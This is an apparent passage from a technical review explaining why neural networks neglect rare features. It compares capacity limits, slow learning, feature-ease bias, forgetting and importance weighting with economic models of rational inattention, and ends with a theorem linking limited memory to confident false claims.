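DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash keeps much of its factual knowledge in large lookup tables beside the main network. Each short sequence of tokens selects some rows of a table, and a context-dependent number called the gate scales their contribution. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Let the Gate Decide* that quantising the tables to about 1 bit per value lowered accuracy on PopQA by 3.9 points. The loss was 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and 1.5 points for the most popular quarter. For example, the original model correctly named Anthony Burgess as the author of *The Pianoplayers*, but the quantised model named Ellen Gilchrist.

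Recommendation systems, which have similar tables, often use more bits for the rows they read most often. In DeepSeek's model, this worked worse than choosing at random. Extra precision for a random 41 per cent of lookups removed 41 per cent of the estimated error, but the same precision for the lookups with the most frequent rows removed only 26 per cent. Common rows mostly belong to function words and stock phrases, which have small gates, so errors in those rows hardly affect the output. In the question about Burgess, the gate was 0.035 for "The" and at least 0.20 for the parts of "Pianoplayers".

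The budget explains this apparent failure of the frequency rule. Chen and colleagues limit the average number of bits the model reads per lookup. Giving a common row more bits helps more often but also uses more of the budget, so frequency cancels out and only importance matters. Frequency would count if the limit were on the bits stored. Rows that had come up more than 1,000 times in a text sample accounted for only 3.8 per cent of the importance in one set of lookups. But by a rough count they make up less than 1 per cent of the rows, so on average they are still more important than the table's rows as a whole.

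It may be hard to know in advance which rows will be common. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, found that allocating bits by frequency didn't help consistently across kinds of text. With a uniform 2 bits per value and a better code, DeepSeek's model scored 43.7 on PopQA, compared with 44.2 with the original tables and 20.9 with no tables. At this precision, the model could keep nearly all of its rare knowledge in a quarter of the space, so there was little need to decide which knowledge to lose.

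### Compressing a large network and training a small one

These studies mostly fit the frequency rule that rarer information is lost first, but the cutoff is less sharp than the rule predicts. Sathyanarayanan and Xu's models lost some facts that every other model knew while keeping about half of those that no other model knew. If all the facts take up similar space, giving up more of the obscure ones to keep the well-known ones would have led to a lower loss. Rounding doesn't allow this trade, because it affects all facts alike and the model isn't adjusted afterwards.

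A small network trained from scratch allocates its capacity as it learns, and it never learns facts below its threshold frequency. Compression instead damages facts that a large network has already learned. Hooker and colleagues' method falls between the two. They removed weights gradually during training, which let the remaining weights adapt. They also note that small dense networks trained from scratch have not matched the accuracy of pruned ones. The number of weights therefore doesn't by itself determine what a network retains, and a compressed model's errors are only indirect evidence of the errors a small model would make.

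How engineers choose the weights to remove also affects what a network loses. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) switched off 729 of the 1,200 attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in a text) in the language model GPT-2-XL. They chose heads that the model did not need to predict Wikipedia text. Perplexity on other Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16, while the number of training passages the model could continue word for word fell from 5,540 to 473. Switching off the same number of heads at random raised perplexity to 147.

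The separation of general ability from memorisation is striking, but a single wrong token makes verbatim recall fail. The model had to reproduce 32 tokens in a row, and if it gets each one right with probability 0.95, it completes only about 19 per cent of passages. A small loss of accuracy on each token can therefore cause a large fall in the count, so the fall doesn't show that the model lost the facts in the passages.

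Distillation, which trains a "student" network to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", comes closer to training a small network from the start. According to *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), students memorised fewer training examples than models with ordinary training and had a lower loss on new text. They did not memorise most of the examples that only the teacher had memorised. The teacher's outputs give the student information that ordinary training labels lack, which may more than make up for what it fails to memorise, so the result may not contradict Feldman's claim that memorising improves accuracy on new data. Average loss can also improve while a model gets worse at rare facts, so a direct test would have to score students on rare facts separately.

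## Reasons other than capacity for ignoring rare features

A network can lack a rare feature even when it has plenty of capacity to represent it. Training may have stopped before the network learned the feature, or the network may have learned an easier feature that served the same purpose. Updates from common examples may also have erased what the network learned from rare ones. All of these can look like a shortage of capacity, because the features they leave out tend to be the same ones a shortage would.

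### Learning speed

Rare patterns take longer to learn. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how much longer for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row with no nonlinear step in between. A single matrix could compute the same outputs, but the deep network learns them differently. Saxe and colleagues split the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with a strength s in the data. If u is the strength that a network with one hidden layer has learned so far, then, starting from small weights,

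τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because the change in each layer's weights is proportional to the weights in the other layer, and both start small. The time to learn a pattern is about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), where ε is the starting value of u. A pattern half as strong therefore takes about twice as long.

This derivation treats all inputs as equally common. To add frequency, suppose that a pattern with full strength 1 appears in a fraction p of examples and that errors on it have importance I. Both numbers multiply the gradient, so in suitable units of time

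du/dt = 2pI · u(1 − u).

Learning speed depends on the product of frequency and importance, which also decides which rare features a network should keep when capacity is short. Suppose two patterns have I = 1 and frequencies of 0.1 and 0.01, and both start at u = 0.001. The common one reaches 0.9 at time 46 and the rare one at time 455. If training stops at time 46, the rare pattern has only reached 0.0025, and a researcher inspecting the network would find almost no sign of it, even though the network had room for both. With a single layer of weights, the rare pattern would have reached about 0.21 by the time the common one reached 0.9, so depth makes the omission much more complete.

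Saxe and colleagues simulated a network with 32 hidden units that had to associate 32 inputs with 1,000 properties each. The network had room for every pattern and learned the strongest ones first, at close to the predicted times. A nonlinear network behaved similarly, although they expect this to depend on the task. According to the same theory, a network learns to tell animals from plants before birds from fish because the broader distinction accounts for more of the data (*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018).

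The 2013 paper also covers hidden layers that are too narrow. With m hidden units, the only stable result of training keeps the m strongest patterns. A narrow network trained for a very long time and a wide one stopped early can therefore miss exactly the same patterns.

### Sensitivity to common features without a capacity limit

*Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that gradient descent can make a network more sensitive to small changes in common features than in rare ones, even when the network's resources aren't limited. People have the same pattern of sensitivity. For example, they detect small rotations best near horizontal and vertical, the most common orientations in natural scenes. The standard explanation in neuroscience, the efficient coding hypothesis, is that this pattern makes the best use of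 limited neural resources.

In one experiment, a linear network learned to reproduce small patches of photographs. Every layer was as wide as the input, so the network had the capacity to copy each patch perfectly. But it learned the components of the images in order, from most to least variable across the dataset. After any finite amount of training, it was more sensitive to the high-variance components, and in theory this difference disappears only after unlimited training.

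Another experiment by Benjamin and colleagues separates frequency from usefulness. They trained a small nonlinear network to classify the orientation of a striped pattern, with the most common orientation appearing three times as often as the rarest. They randomly deleted labels, more often for the common orientations, until the dataset contained the same total information about each one. The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations. However, frequency alone wasn't enough for the network to learn a feature that carried no information about the labels.

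Frequency also had a causal effect in a large image classifier. When Benjamin and colleagues shifted every hue in the training images by 90 degrees, the network's sensitivity to hue shifted to match. But networks trained on images rotated by 45 degrees kept some of their sensitivity to horizontal and vertical orientations, which the researchers attribute partly to the way some architectures sample a rectangular grid of pixels.

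These are differences of degree, and none of the experiments shows a network dropping a feature completely. But they do mean that we can't conclude a network was short of capacity just because it represents common features better than rare ones.

### A preference for easy features

A network may represent one feature much better than another even when the two are equally frequent and equally useful. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures in which colour and shape both identified the class perfectly. After training, a simple decoder could read colour from the network's activations almost without error. Shape was considerably harder to read, and in some layers it was harder than before training. When shape and texture both identified the class, shape was easier to read. In both cases, the feature that was easier to read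 after training was also easier to read from untrained networks.

Colour already gives the answer here, so once the network uses it, ignoring shape adds nothing to the loss. The marginal value of shape is then zero, and the marginal value rule would leave it out too. Ease only determines which of the two features the network learns first.

A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the rule. Hermann and Lampinen gave networks strings of 32 binary digits containing two features. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature, while the hard one required XOR, which depends on whether digits differ and needs a hidden layer. The hard feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, but networks sometimes suppressed it in favour of an easy feature that predicted the label less well. If the easy feature were right 80 per cent of the time, for example, relying on it alone would produce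 twice as many errors as relying on the hard one. However, there were only 256 training examples, so the networks may have memorised the exceptions, which would have left little error from which to learn the hard feature.

A network can represent an easy feature more strongly than a hard one even when it computes both perfectly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network to compute two unrelated features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one binary input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network reached perfect accuracy on new examples for both, so it had enough capacity for them. But the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. A plot of the two main directions of variation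 showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one.

Learning order explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. They then counted all the variation due to the four inputs that determine the hard feature, because a network can compute that feature through various intermediate steps. The gap disappeared when they used this broader measure and trained the network on the hard feature first. They also found similar biases towards features more common in the training data, and *Representation biases* (2025) cites work that found such biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

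A feature that is only weakly represented in a network's activations may be rare, hard to compute or learned late, and the network may still use it without error. A hard feature can also take up more capacity than an easy one, which would be a good reason to drop it if capacity were short. A shortage of capacity can't explain the result of Lampinen and colleagues, because their network kept both the hard and the easy feature.

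### Forgetting rare tasks between exposures

A network can learn something from a rare example and lose it before the next one arrives. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied this with 32 artificial regression tasks that appeared with unequal frequency, in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. Each task depends on several directions in the input, some of which carry more signal than others. The network passes every input through a shared layer of width N and then applies a separate linear readout for each task.

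They prove that the best such network keeps the N directions with the highest *utility*, defined as the frequency of the task times the signal in the direction. This is the frequency-times-importance rule applied to directions. For example, suppose the frequency of the kth task is proportional to 1/k and the signal in its jth direction is proportional to 1/j². The second direction of the most common task then has the same utility as the first direction of the fourth task. In this example, the network needs about 46 dimensions to represent the main direction of the rarest task, because it uses 14 of them for further directions of more common tasks. A task can therefore be poorly represented because it is complicated, as well as because it is rare.

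The order of the training examples affects how much a network forgets. Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task for a set number of steps and then put all the missed examples into one batch, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. The task made up about 0.06 per cent of examples, so after a gap of 1,280 steps, about 400 of the 512 examples in a batch had to come from it. Longer gaps weakened the representation of the rare task at every width, although they would not affect an ideal learner with limited memory, since only the overall frequency affects the average loss. The effect was much larger in narrow networks, which picked up some of the task at each exposure and lost nearly all of it before the next.

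In the simplest case, one neuron serves a common task and a rare one. Each update on the common task multiplies the neuron's small alignment with the rare task by about 1 − 2η, where η is the step size. After G such updates, about e^(−2ηG) of the alignment remains. With η = 0.001, the neuron keeps 88 per cent of the alignment after 64 steps but only 8 per cent after 1,280.

A wider network forgets less because it can solve the common tasks almost completely. The small errors that remain cause only small updates, which no longer overwrite the weights used for the rare task. In a narrow network, the common tasks always have some error left, so their updates keep changing every dimension.

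Forgetting is hard to separate from a lack of capacity. Huang and colleagues show that a rare direction can permanently displace a common one only if its utility exceeds the shadow price, which is the utility of the weakest direction the network has kept. When the rare direction's utility is below that price, forgetting is how gradient descent carries out the allocation, because training on the common features reclaims the dimension after every exposure to the rare task. But networks of intermediate width learned the rare task when the gaps between exposures were short and failed when they were long. They had room for the task, and its frequency was the same in both cases, so forgetting alone caused those failures.

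### A rare rule in ordinary text

Huang and colleagues also tested language models of five sizes, from about 7 million to 4.7 billion parameters, by adding a made-up task to ordinary training text. They gave 100 random tokens a hidden ranking. The model saw two of the tokens and had to predict a third that indicated whether the first ranked below the second. The researchers kept half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing, so the model had to work out the ranking and not just memorise pairs. The task's frequency ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches.

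Only the larger models learned the task at low frequencies. When the task appeared at least ten times per batch, models of all sizes had about the same loss on it once they had reached the same loss on ordinary text. With one example per batch, the smaller models departed from this pattern one after another, and their loss on the task levelled off.

A ranking of 100 tokens takes only about 525 bits to store, a tiny part of what even the smallest model can hold. But as with the invented biographies, ordinary text may be a better use of those bits, so either limited capacity or forgetting could explain the result. Performance also fell when the researchers grouped the examples, giving 100 every 100 batches instead of one per batch, which is better evidence for forgetting.

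Huang and colleagues also looked at the weights that mattered most for the task. In a model with 29 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often pointed partly along the direction that affected the task, with an average cosine similarity of 0.10 and wide variation between batches. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the average was almost exactly zero. These results fit the proposed mechanism, forgetting, but the researchers didn't train the small models for much longer to see whether those models would catch up. They present forgetting as one explanation, alongside limits on what a network can express and how efficiently it uses data.

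### How sharing dimensions changes learning speed

In the theories so far, a network learns common features first and rare ones much later. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that this order can break down when features share dimensions. Their network receives 1,024 features with frequencies proportional to rank^(−a) and must output each one multiplied by a fixed coefficient.

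When every feature has its own dimension, the network learns them in order of frequency. If all the coefficients are equal, the loss falls with training time t as t^(−(a−1)/a). For a = 1.1 the exponent is only 0.09, so halving the loss means multiplying the training time by about 2,000. But when the features had to share 128 to 512 dimensions, the exponent was close to 1 whatever their frequencies, so halving the loss only required about doubling the training time. At one point in training, the network without shared dimensions had learned about 400 features and barely started on the rest, while the network with shared dimensions was learning all 1,024 at similar rates.

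Chen and colleagues attribute this to mixing. Each feature has a random direction in the narrow layer, so every weight receives a signal from both common and rare features. For part of training, the narrow network even had a lower loss than the wide one. Its loss then levelled off at a value set by its width, while the wide network could keep improving.

The networks compared differ in more than width. Only the narrow one had a ReLU and a bias, and the exponent of 1 appeared only with these. The task probably helps too, because when all the coefficients are equal, the network only has to copy its input, and weights that copy common features also copy rare ones that share their dimensions. The exponent also stayed near 1 when the coefficients were unequal, but they still followed a smooth rule. What a network learns about common facts may help much less with an arbitrary rare one.

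This also helps explain the contrast with the narrow networks of Huang and colleagues, which kept losing the rare task. Those networks had linear readouts, and without a ReLU, sharing a dimension helps little. Whether a narrow layer speeds up or prevents the learning of rare features seems to depend on whether the network can filter out the interference.

### Why importance weights can fade

Giving more weight to errors on rare features often has little lasting effect, although it would be an obvious remedy if networks neglected these features because they contribute little to the loss. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained classifiers with class weights in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights made a clear difference early in training, but after enough training most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted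 ones.

The equation for learning speed predicts the early effect, since importance multiplies the gradient just as frequency does. The effect fades because these networks had enough capacity to fit every training example. If a network can bring all the errors to zero, the same solution is best whatever positive weights the errors have.

Classifiers never quite reach zero loss, so the argument for them needs one more step. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading through *margins*, which measure how far each example is on the correct side of the decision boundary. Roughly speaking, an example with weight w and a large margin m has a loss of

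w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

Giving an example a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing its margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. To compensate, the network has to make that example's margin 5.5 larger. This matters a great deal when typical margins are around 1. But once a network fits all its training examples, further training keeps increasing every margin, and when margins are around 100, a difference of 5.5 hardly affects the position of the decision boundary.

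Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation (essentially weight decay) restored some of the effect of importance weighting, while dropout did not. The formula suggests that this is because smaller network weights stop the margins from growing indefinitely. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, also restores part of the effect, but how much depends on settings unrelated to the importance weights. Training always stops after a finite number of steps, and the survey notes that importance weights can still affect how well a network generalises at that point.

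Importance weights should matter most when capacity is short. With spare capacity, the shadow price is zero, so a feature is worth representing if its marginal value is positive, and multiplying or dividing that value by 256 leaves it positive. When capacity is fully used, the shadow price is above zero, and the same change can move a feature's marginal value from above the shadow price to below it, or the reverse. For example, a linear network with one dimension for two equally common features, with importances of 1 and 0.5, drops the second. If the second feature's importance rises to 2, the network drops the first instead. With two dimensions, it keeps both features in either case.

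Weight decay penalises the weights a network uses to represent a feature, even when the network has dimensions to spare, as in the autoencoders that lost rare features despite adequate width. If importance weights still make a large difference late in training, something is limiting the network, but it could be regularisation rather than size.

### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can change a network's width, its training time or its data and see whether the missing features appear. The table shows the result to expect if one cause acts alone. In the third test, neutral filler replaces the frequent items, so the rare ones appear no more often than before.

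| Cause | Wider network, same training | Same width, longer training | Frequent items replaced by filler | Same frequency, shorter gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity | Rare features appear | Little change | Rare features appear | Little change |
| Slow learning | Little change | Rare features appear | Little change | Little change |
| Preference for easy features | Little change | Helps only if errors remain | Helps if it removes an easier substitute | Little change |
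| Forgetting | Rare features appear | Little change | Rare features appear | Rare features appear |

Widening the network is the most common test of whether limited capacity is the cause, but probably the least conclusive, because wider networks also forget less and often learn more from each example. Chen and colleagues found that a wide network that gives each feature its own dimension can temporarily lag behind a narrow one whose features share dimensions, so a comparison partway through training could hide a real benefit of width.

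Longer training is more informative, but it has to be long enough. If learning time is proportional to 1/p, training ten times as long extends learning only to patterns about a tenth as frequent. A run of that length would therefore prove little if the network failed to learn a pattern a hundred times rarer than any it already knew. Gu and colleagues' results on this test were mixed, because their language models sometimes did learn facts from below the threshold in very long runs.

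Removing frequent items tests most directly whether they were taking up space that rare ones could use. But unless filler replaces them, the remaining items also get a larger share of training, as they did when Gu and colleagues discarded some biographies. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, show how much this can matter. They trained language models on strings from artificial grammars and showed them a string less often once they had learned it. The models then learned the harder strings better, and often did better on average. A model mostly keeps a string it has learned, so this method frees little capacity, and most of the improvement must come from more training on strings the model hasn't yet learned.

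Even with filler, the first three tests give the same results whether the cause is capacity or forgetting, so telling them apart requires changing the gaps. It would also help to start with a network that has already learned the rare feature. If the network keeps the feature during ordinary training, it had room for the feature and originally failed to learn it. If the feature fades, either capacity or forgetting could be the cause.

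Huang and colleagues ran several of these tests on their regression networks. They extended training from 100,000 to a million steps at six widths between 8 and 256. The loss on tasks whose directions fell below the predicted cutoff stayed close to that of a constant guess throughout, while wider networks had learned equally frequent tasks within the first 100,000 steps. Slow learning is therefore unlikely to explain why the narrow networks failed to learn these tasks. At intermediate width, shorter gaps repaired the failures. Together, these results suggest that capacity and forgetting both cause neglect in the same set of tasks, and that capacity decides the outcome in the narrowest networks.

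## How the allocation compares with economic models of limited attention

When limited capacity does decide what a network drops, the problem is one that economists have studied in people. A shopper can't check every price and a manager can't read every report, so they must choose which information to ignore. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models a person whose observations can affect their actions only through a communication channel with a limited capacity in bits. Economists call the resulting theory rational inattention.

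The theory measures attention by *mutual information*. If x is the state of the world and y is the action a person takes, this is

I(y; x) = H(x) − E[H(x | y)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is the average amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state, so it is zero for someone who does the same thing whatever happens. Sims put a fixed limit on this quantity, while many later models charge a price for each unit. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field, stress that people in these models are otherwise free to choose what to learn. They can ask about any variable or any mixture of variables, and accept an answer as rough as they like.

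### Three variables and three bits

Suppose a manager sets the prices of three products, and the best price for each depends on a random change in its own cost. The changes are independent and normally distributed, with variance σᵢ² for product i, and setting its price e away from the best one loses wᵢe². If the manager ignores the change in product i's cost, the average loss is vᵢ = wᵢσᵢ². The loss from dropping a feature in the small autoencoder has the same form, importance times variance, when the bias supplies the mean.

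Learning a normally distributed variable to within a mean squared error of D takes at least ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits. After spending Rᵢ bits on product i, the manager's remaining loss is therefore

vᵢ · 2^(−2Rᵢ),

so each bit cuts the loss to a quarter. The marginal value of attention to a product is 2 ln 2 times its remaining loss. If one product has a larger remaining loss than another, moving a little attention to it lowers the total. At the best allocation, every product that gets any attention has the same remaining loss, θ, and products that start below θ get none:

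Rᵢ = max(0, ½ log₂(vᵢ/θ)).

θ takes the value that makes the bits add up to the budget. With weighted variances of 16, 4 and 0.5 and a budget of 3 bits, θ is 1.

| Weighted variance | Bits | Remaining loss | Response to a cost change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 94% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |

The total loss is 2.5, compared with 20.5 if the manager ignores everything. Giving each product one bit would produce a loss of 5.1, and giving the first product all three bits would produce a loss of 4.75. The third product gets no attention until the budget exceeds 4 bits, because θ does not fall below 0.5 until then.

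The last column gives the average share of a cost change that the manager passes on in the price. Maćkowiak and colleagues derive it for a manager who pays λ per unit of attention. In the notation used here, the share is max(0, 1 − λ/(2vᵢ)), so θ equals λ/2. The manager passes on less than the full change because their impression of it is noisy, so their best estimate stays closer to what they expected beforehand.

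### Attention without noise

Gabaix (2014), in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, reaches almost the same formula without measuring information. Gabaix's agent replaces each variable xᵢ with mᵢxᵢ, where mᵢ is the attention it receives, from 0 to 1. Incomplete attention leads to a loss of ½vᵢ(1 − mᵢ)², and attention has a psychological cost of κmᵢ. Minimising the sum gives

mᵢ = max(0, 1 − κ/vᵢ),

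or max(0, 1 − κ/σᵢ²) when the stakes are 1. For example, Gabaix cites a study that found people took taxes into account with a weight of only 0.35.

With κ = 1, Gabaix's agent gives the manager's three variables attention of 0.94, 0.75 and 0, the same as the responses in the table. But the mean squared errors, weighted by the stakes, are 0.06, 0.25 and 0.5, so they are no longer equal for the two variables that get attention. Gabaix's agent underestimates each change by a fixed fraction, whereas Sims's agent also makes random errors.

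The cut-off depends on the form of the cost. If the cost of attending to a variable is the same for any amount of attention, the agent gives the variable full attention or none. If the cost rises with the square of attention, every variable gets some. Of the costs Gabaix considers, only the linear one both leaves some variables out and lets attention rise gradually from zero. Returns to capacity had a similar effect in the quadratic network, which divided its dimensions gradually among sparse features but gave each dense feature a full dimension or none.

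### Where the rules agree

In all of these models, as in the network's marginal value rule, a shadow price sets a cut-off. They differ in what they limit and in what happens above the cut-off.

| Model | Limit | Nothing for | Partial treatment for | Full treatment for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian attention | Bits per decision | Weighted variance up to θ | Everything above θ | Nothing, on a finite budget |
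| Gabaix's agent | Linear cost of attention | Weighted variance up to κ | Everything above κ | Nothing, if κ is above zero |
| Quadratic network with sparse features | Dimensions | Low importance | Intermediate importance | High importance |
| Ideal learner of facts | Bits of memory | Frequency below the threshold | Facts at the threshold | Frequency above the threshold |

Neither attention model in the table has an equivalent of a dedicated dimension. Learning a normally distributed variable exactly would take infinitely many bits, so some error always remains. This depends partly on how the models measure the cost of information. *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs* (Csaba, 2021) analyses a family of cost measures that includes mutual information, and finds that under some of the others an agent may learn an event with certainty.

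The comparison also depends on the manager having three separate prices to set. If there were only one price, and the best price depended on the sum of the three cost changes, a manager under rational inattention would learn about the sum directly and respond to all three changes in the same proportion. Gabaix's agent gives attention to each variable separately, so it would still ignore the third. The autoencoder has to output every feature separately, so it is more like the manager with three prices. A network that only needed the total could save capacity by representing the total.

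### Looking up a rare fact and storing it

The manager's costs change a little before every decision, but most features of real data are usually absent. The Gaussian formula isn't reliable for them. Sims, in *Rational Inattention: A Research Agenda*, points out that normally distributed uncertainty is optimal for problems with a quadratic loss, but that economists have often assumed it where they can't justify it this way. To see how an information channel treats rare events, it helps to return to the definition of mutual information, which Csaba writes as

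I = Σ_ω μ(ω) · D(P_ω ‖ P̄).

Here μ(ω) is the probability of state ω, P_ω is the distribution of signals the agent receives in that state, and P̄ is the average of these distributions over all states. D measures how far P_ω is from P̄. A state that occurs once in a thousand decisions therefore has a weight of one thousandth in the cost of attention. The benefit of acting well in that state has the same weight, so the state's frequency largely cancels out.

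How often a fact is needed affects whether it is worth storing, but not whether it is worth looking up when needed. Suppose a fact contains 10 bits, a question calls for it with probability p, and having the answer then reduces loss by 10 bits. Someone who can look up the answer after hearing the question processes 10p bits on average and reduces loss by 10p bits on average, so each bit processed removes one bit of loss, no matter how rare the question is. A network without access to outside information has to keep the answer in its weights, where it takes up 10 bits all the time. The average reduction in loss is still 10p bits, so each stored bit removes only p bits. If the shadow price of storage is 0.001 bits of loss per stored bit, the network should store the fact when p is above 0.001 and drop it when p is below.

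This is the threshold frequency in the experiments with invented biographies. The channel has no such threshold as long as the agent knows which question has come up. If the agent also has to notice whether the question has come up, a rare question takes somewhat more capacity per occurrence because it is more surprising. The table's third column includes this extra capacity for an agent who reports both the question and the answer in full.

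| Frequency p | Loss removed per bit processed, question known | Loss removed per bit processed, question noticed too | Loss removed per bit stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.000001 |

The value of a stored bit falls 100,000-fold from the first row to the last, while the value of a processed bit falls by at most about half.

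Rare events can still go unnoticed in a channel model, because Maćkowiak and colleagues show that a strong enough prior belief stops all attention. Suppose an alarm should sound only during a rare event, and either kind of mistake loses an amount S. If attention costs c per bit, their optimality conditions imply that the agent ignores the event when its probability is below

1/(1 + 2^(S/c)).

The threshold probability below which a channel neglects an event is about 1 in 1,000 when S is worth 10 bits of attention, and about 1 in a million when S is worth 20 bits. Doubling the stakes in this case lowers the threshold about a thousandfold, whereas doubling the loss that a stored fact removes only halves its threshold. A channel therefore neglects rare events only if they are extremely rare or don't matter much.

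People don't always behave like this channel. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made larger errors when a signal appeared in an unusual place on a screen. The standard model, which measures attention by mutual information, predicts that errors don't depend on how likely the place is. Maćkowiak and colleagues suggest the model fails here because people have to search the screen with their eyes and can't simply receive the most useful signal. Human attention in this experiment was closer to the network's frequency rule than the standard model predicts.

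### Planning before the event

Economic models do predict a strong frequency effect when people have to think before they know what will happen. In Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's *Lack of Preparation for Rare Events*, agents with limited information prepare actions for several contingencies in advance. They divide their effort so that the probability of each contingency times the expected loss if it happens is the same. An event a hundred times rarer therefore has an expected loss a hundred times as large when it happens, unless the agent hasn't prepared for it at all.

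For example, suppose a firm has 3 bits to divide between a plan for normal times, with a probability of 99 per cent, and a plan for a crisis, with a probability of 1 per cent. The best action in each is uncertain, with a weighted variance of 16, and knowing one doesn't help with the other. Multiplying the variances by the probabilities gives 15.84 for normal times and 0.16 for the crisis. The firm should use all 3 bits for normal times, which reduces the loss there to 0.25, and have no plan for the crisis, where the loss stays at 16. If it could wait to see which situation it was in before using the bits, it could reduce the loss to 0.25 in either.

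A trained network is like the firm that plans ahead, because training fixes its weights before it receives any questions. In Sundaresan's (2022) *Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence*, agents also prepare for possible states of the world, and their best policy is to ignore sufficiently unlikely ones. The distinction between channels and storage therefore doesn't quite match the distinction between people and machines.

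Correlation has a similar effect in these models and in the network experiments. In an earlier version of their paper, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt predict that people will be unprepared for an event when it is improbable and the right response to it is uncorrelated with the right response in normal times. Their third condition, that people want to act as others do, has no obvious counterpart in a network. If the responses were correlated, planning for normal times would also help in a crisis, much as a network can partly recover a rare word from the common words that accompany it.

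### What replaces the missing information

An agent who pays no attention to a variable acts on prior expectations about it. Gabaix's agent replaces an ignored price with a default, typically its long-run average. The small autoencoder does the same when its bias outputs the mean of a dropped feature. In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks*, Leibfried and Braun (2016) give the general rule that an agent with no resources for telling situations apart takes the single action that is best on average across them.

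A language model can also fall back on a prior, but the result may look quite different from outside. If the model knows nothing about where a person studied, its best prediction spreads the probability evenly over all universities. That prediction isn't misleading, but any single university the model names will almost certainly be wrong. In principle, a user could tell from the low probability that the answer is a guess.

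The warning can disappear when a model has to judge whether claims are true. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) proves that a learner with limited memory does best to give some false claims the same high confidence as facts. In its setup, a tiny, random fraction of a huge set of plausible claims are facts. The learner gives each claim a score x between 0 and 1, and the loss is −ln x for a fact and −ln(1 − x) for a false claim. Every claim outside the list of known facts counts as false, so the learner's errors can't come from facts it has never seen. They also can't come from errors in the data or failures of training, because the setup excludes both.

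Guo and Li show that there is exactly one best way to use the memory. The learner gives the same score, x*, to every fact and to a fraction q* of the false claims, and gives the other false claims a score of 0. This takes log₂(1/q*) bits per fact, the same as for a model that simply accepts or rejects claims, so with 5 bits per fact, one false claim in 32 still gets the same score as the facts. The new result is that the false claims the learner can't rule out get the same score as the facts even when it can express any degree of doubt.

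A learner does better to remember every fact with some uncertainty than to forget some and be sure of the rest. Suppose facts and false claims have equal weight in training. With 5 bits per fact, the best score for a fact is 32/33, or about 0.97, and the average losses on facts and false claims add up to 0.14. A learner that forgot half the facts would have a total loss of at least 0.95, even if it recognised the other half perfectly. It couldn't give a forgotten fact a score of 0, because the loss would be infinite. It also couldn't tell forgotten facts from ordinary false claims, so it would have to give them all a score of about 1/3.

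The confidence of 97 per cent is correct for the training mixture, in which facts and false claims were equally common, but it becomes seriously wrong when the mixture changes. If only one claim in a thousand were true, about 3 per cent of the claims with this score would be facts. No cut-off on the score could separate those facts from the false claims, and eliminating the false claims would require either unlimited memory or rejecting every fact.

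### Tests with random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random 15-letter strings, called facts, and reject all others. As predicted, some of the other strings scored as high as the facts. The scores didn't fall on exactly two values, and when the loss put little weight on facts, the scores for both groups spread out. Even so, in the main experiments the networks used only about 12 per cent more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. Giving facts more weight improved recall but led the networks to accept many more of the other strings.

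They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, by training a small set of added weights while leaving the originals fixed. It learned 10,000 facts, either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. It used 14 to 22 per cent more information than the minimum, with no clear advantage for the ISBNs, although it could have encountered regularities in them before fine-tuning. The added weights stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter, compared with about 2 in the small transformers, so the number of trainable parameters can greatly overstate the memory available for a particular set of facts.

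These results explain confident errors better than they explain which facts a model loses. All the facts in the theorem are equally important, so it doesn't show how a learner should treat rare ones. The confident errors result from the task rather than from a difference between storage and attention, since Guo and Li also measure memory by mutual information. Maćkowiak and colleagues discuss an employer who pays for information about a job applicant and then hires or rejects them. The employer wants to know only whether the applicant is good enough, so the best signal is a yes or no that is sometimes wrong. The manager setting prices makes errors of degree instead, because a price can be slightly too high.

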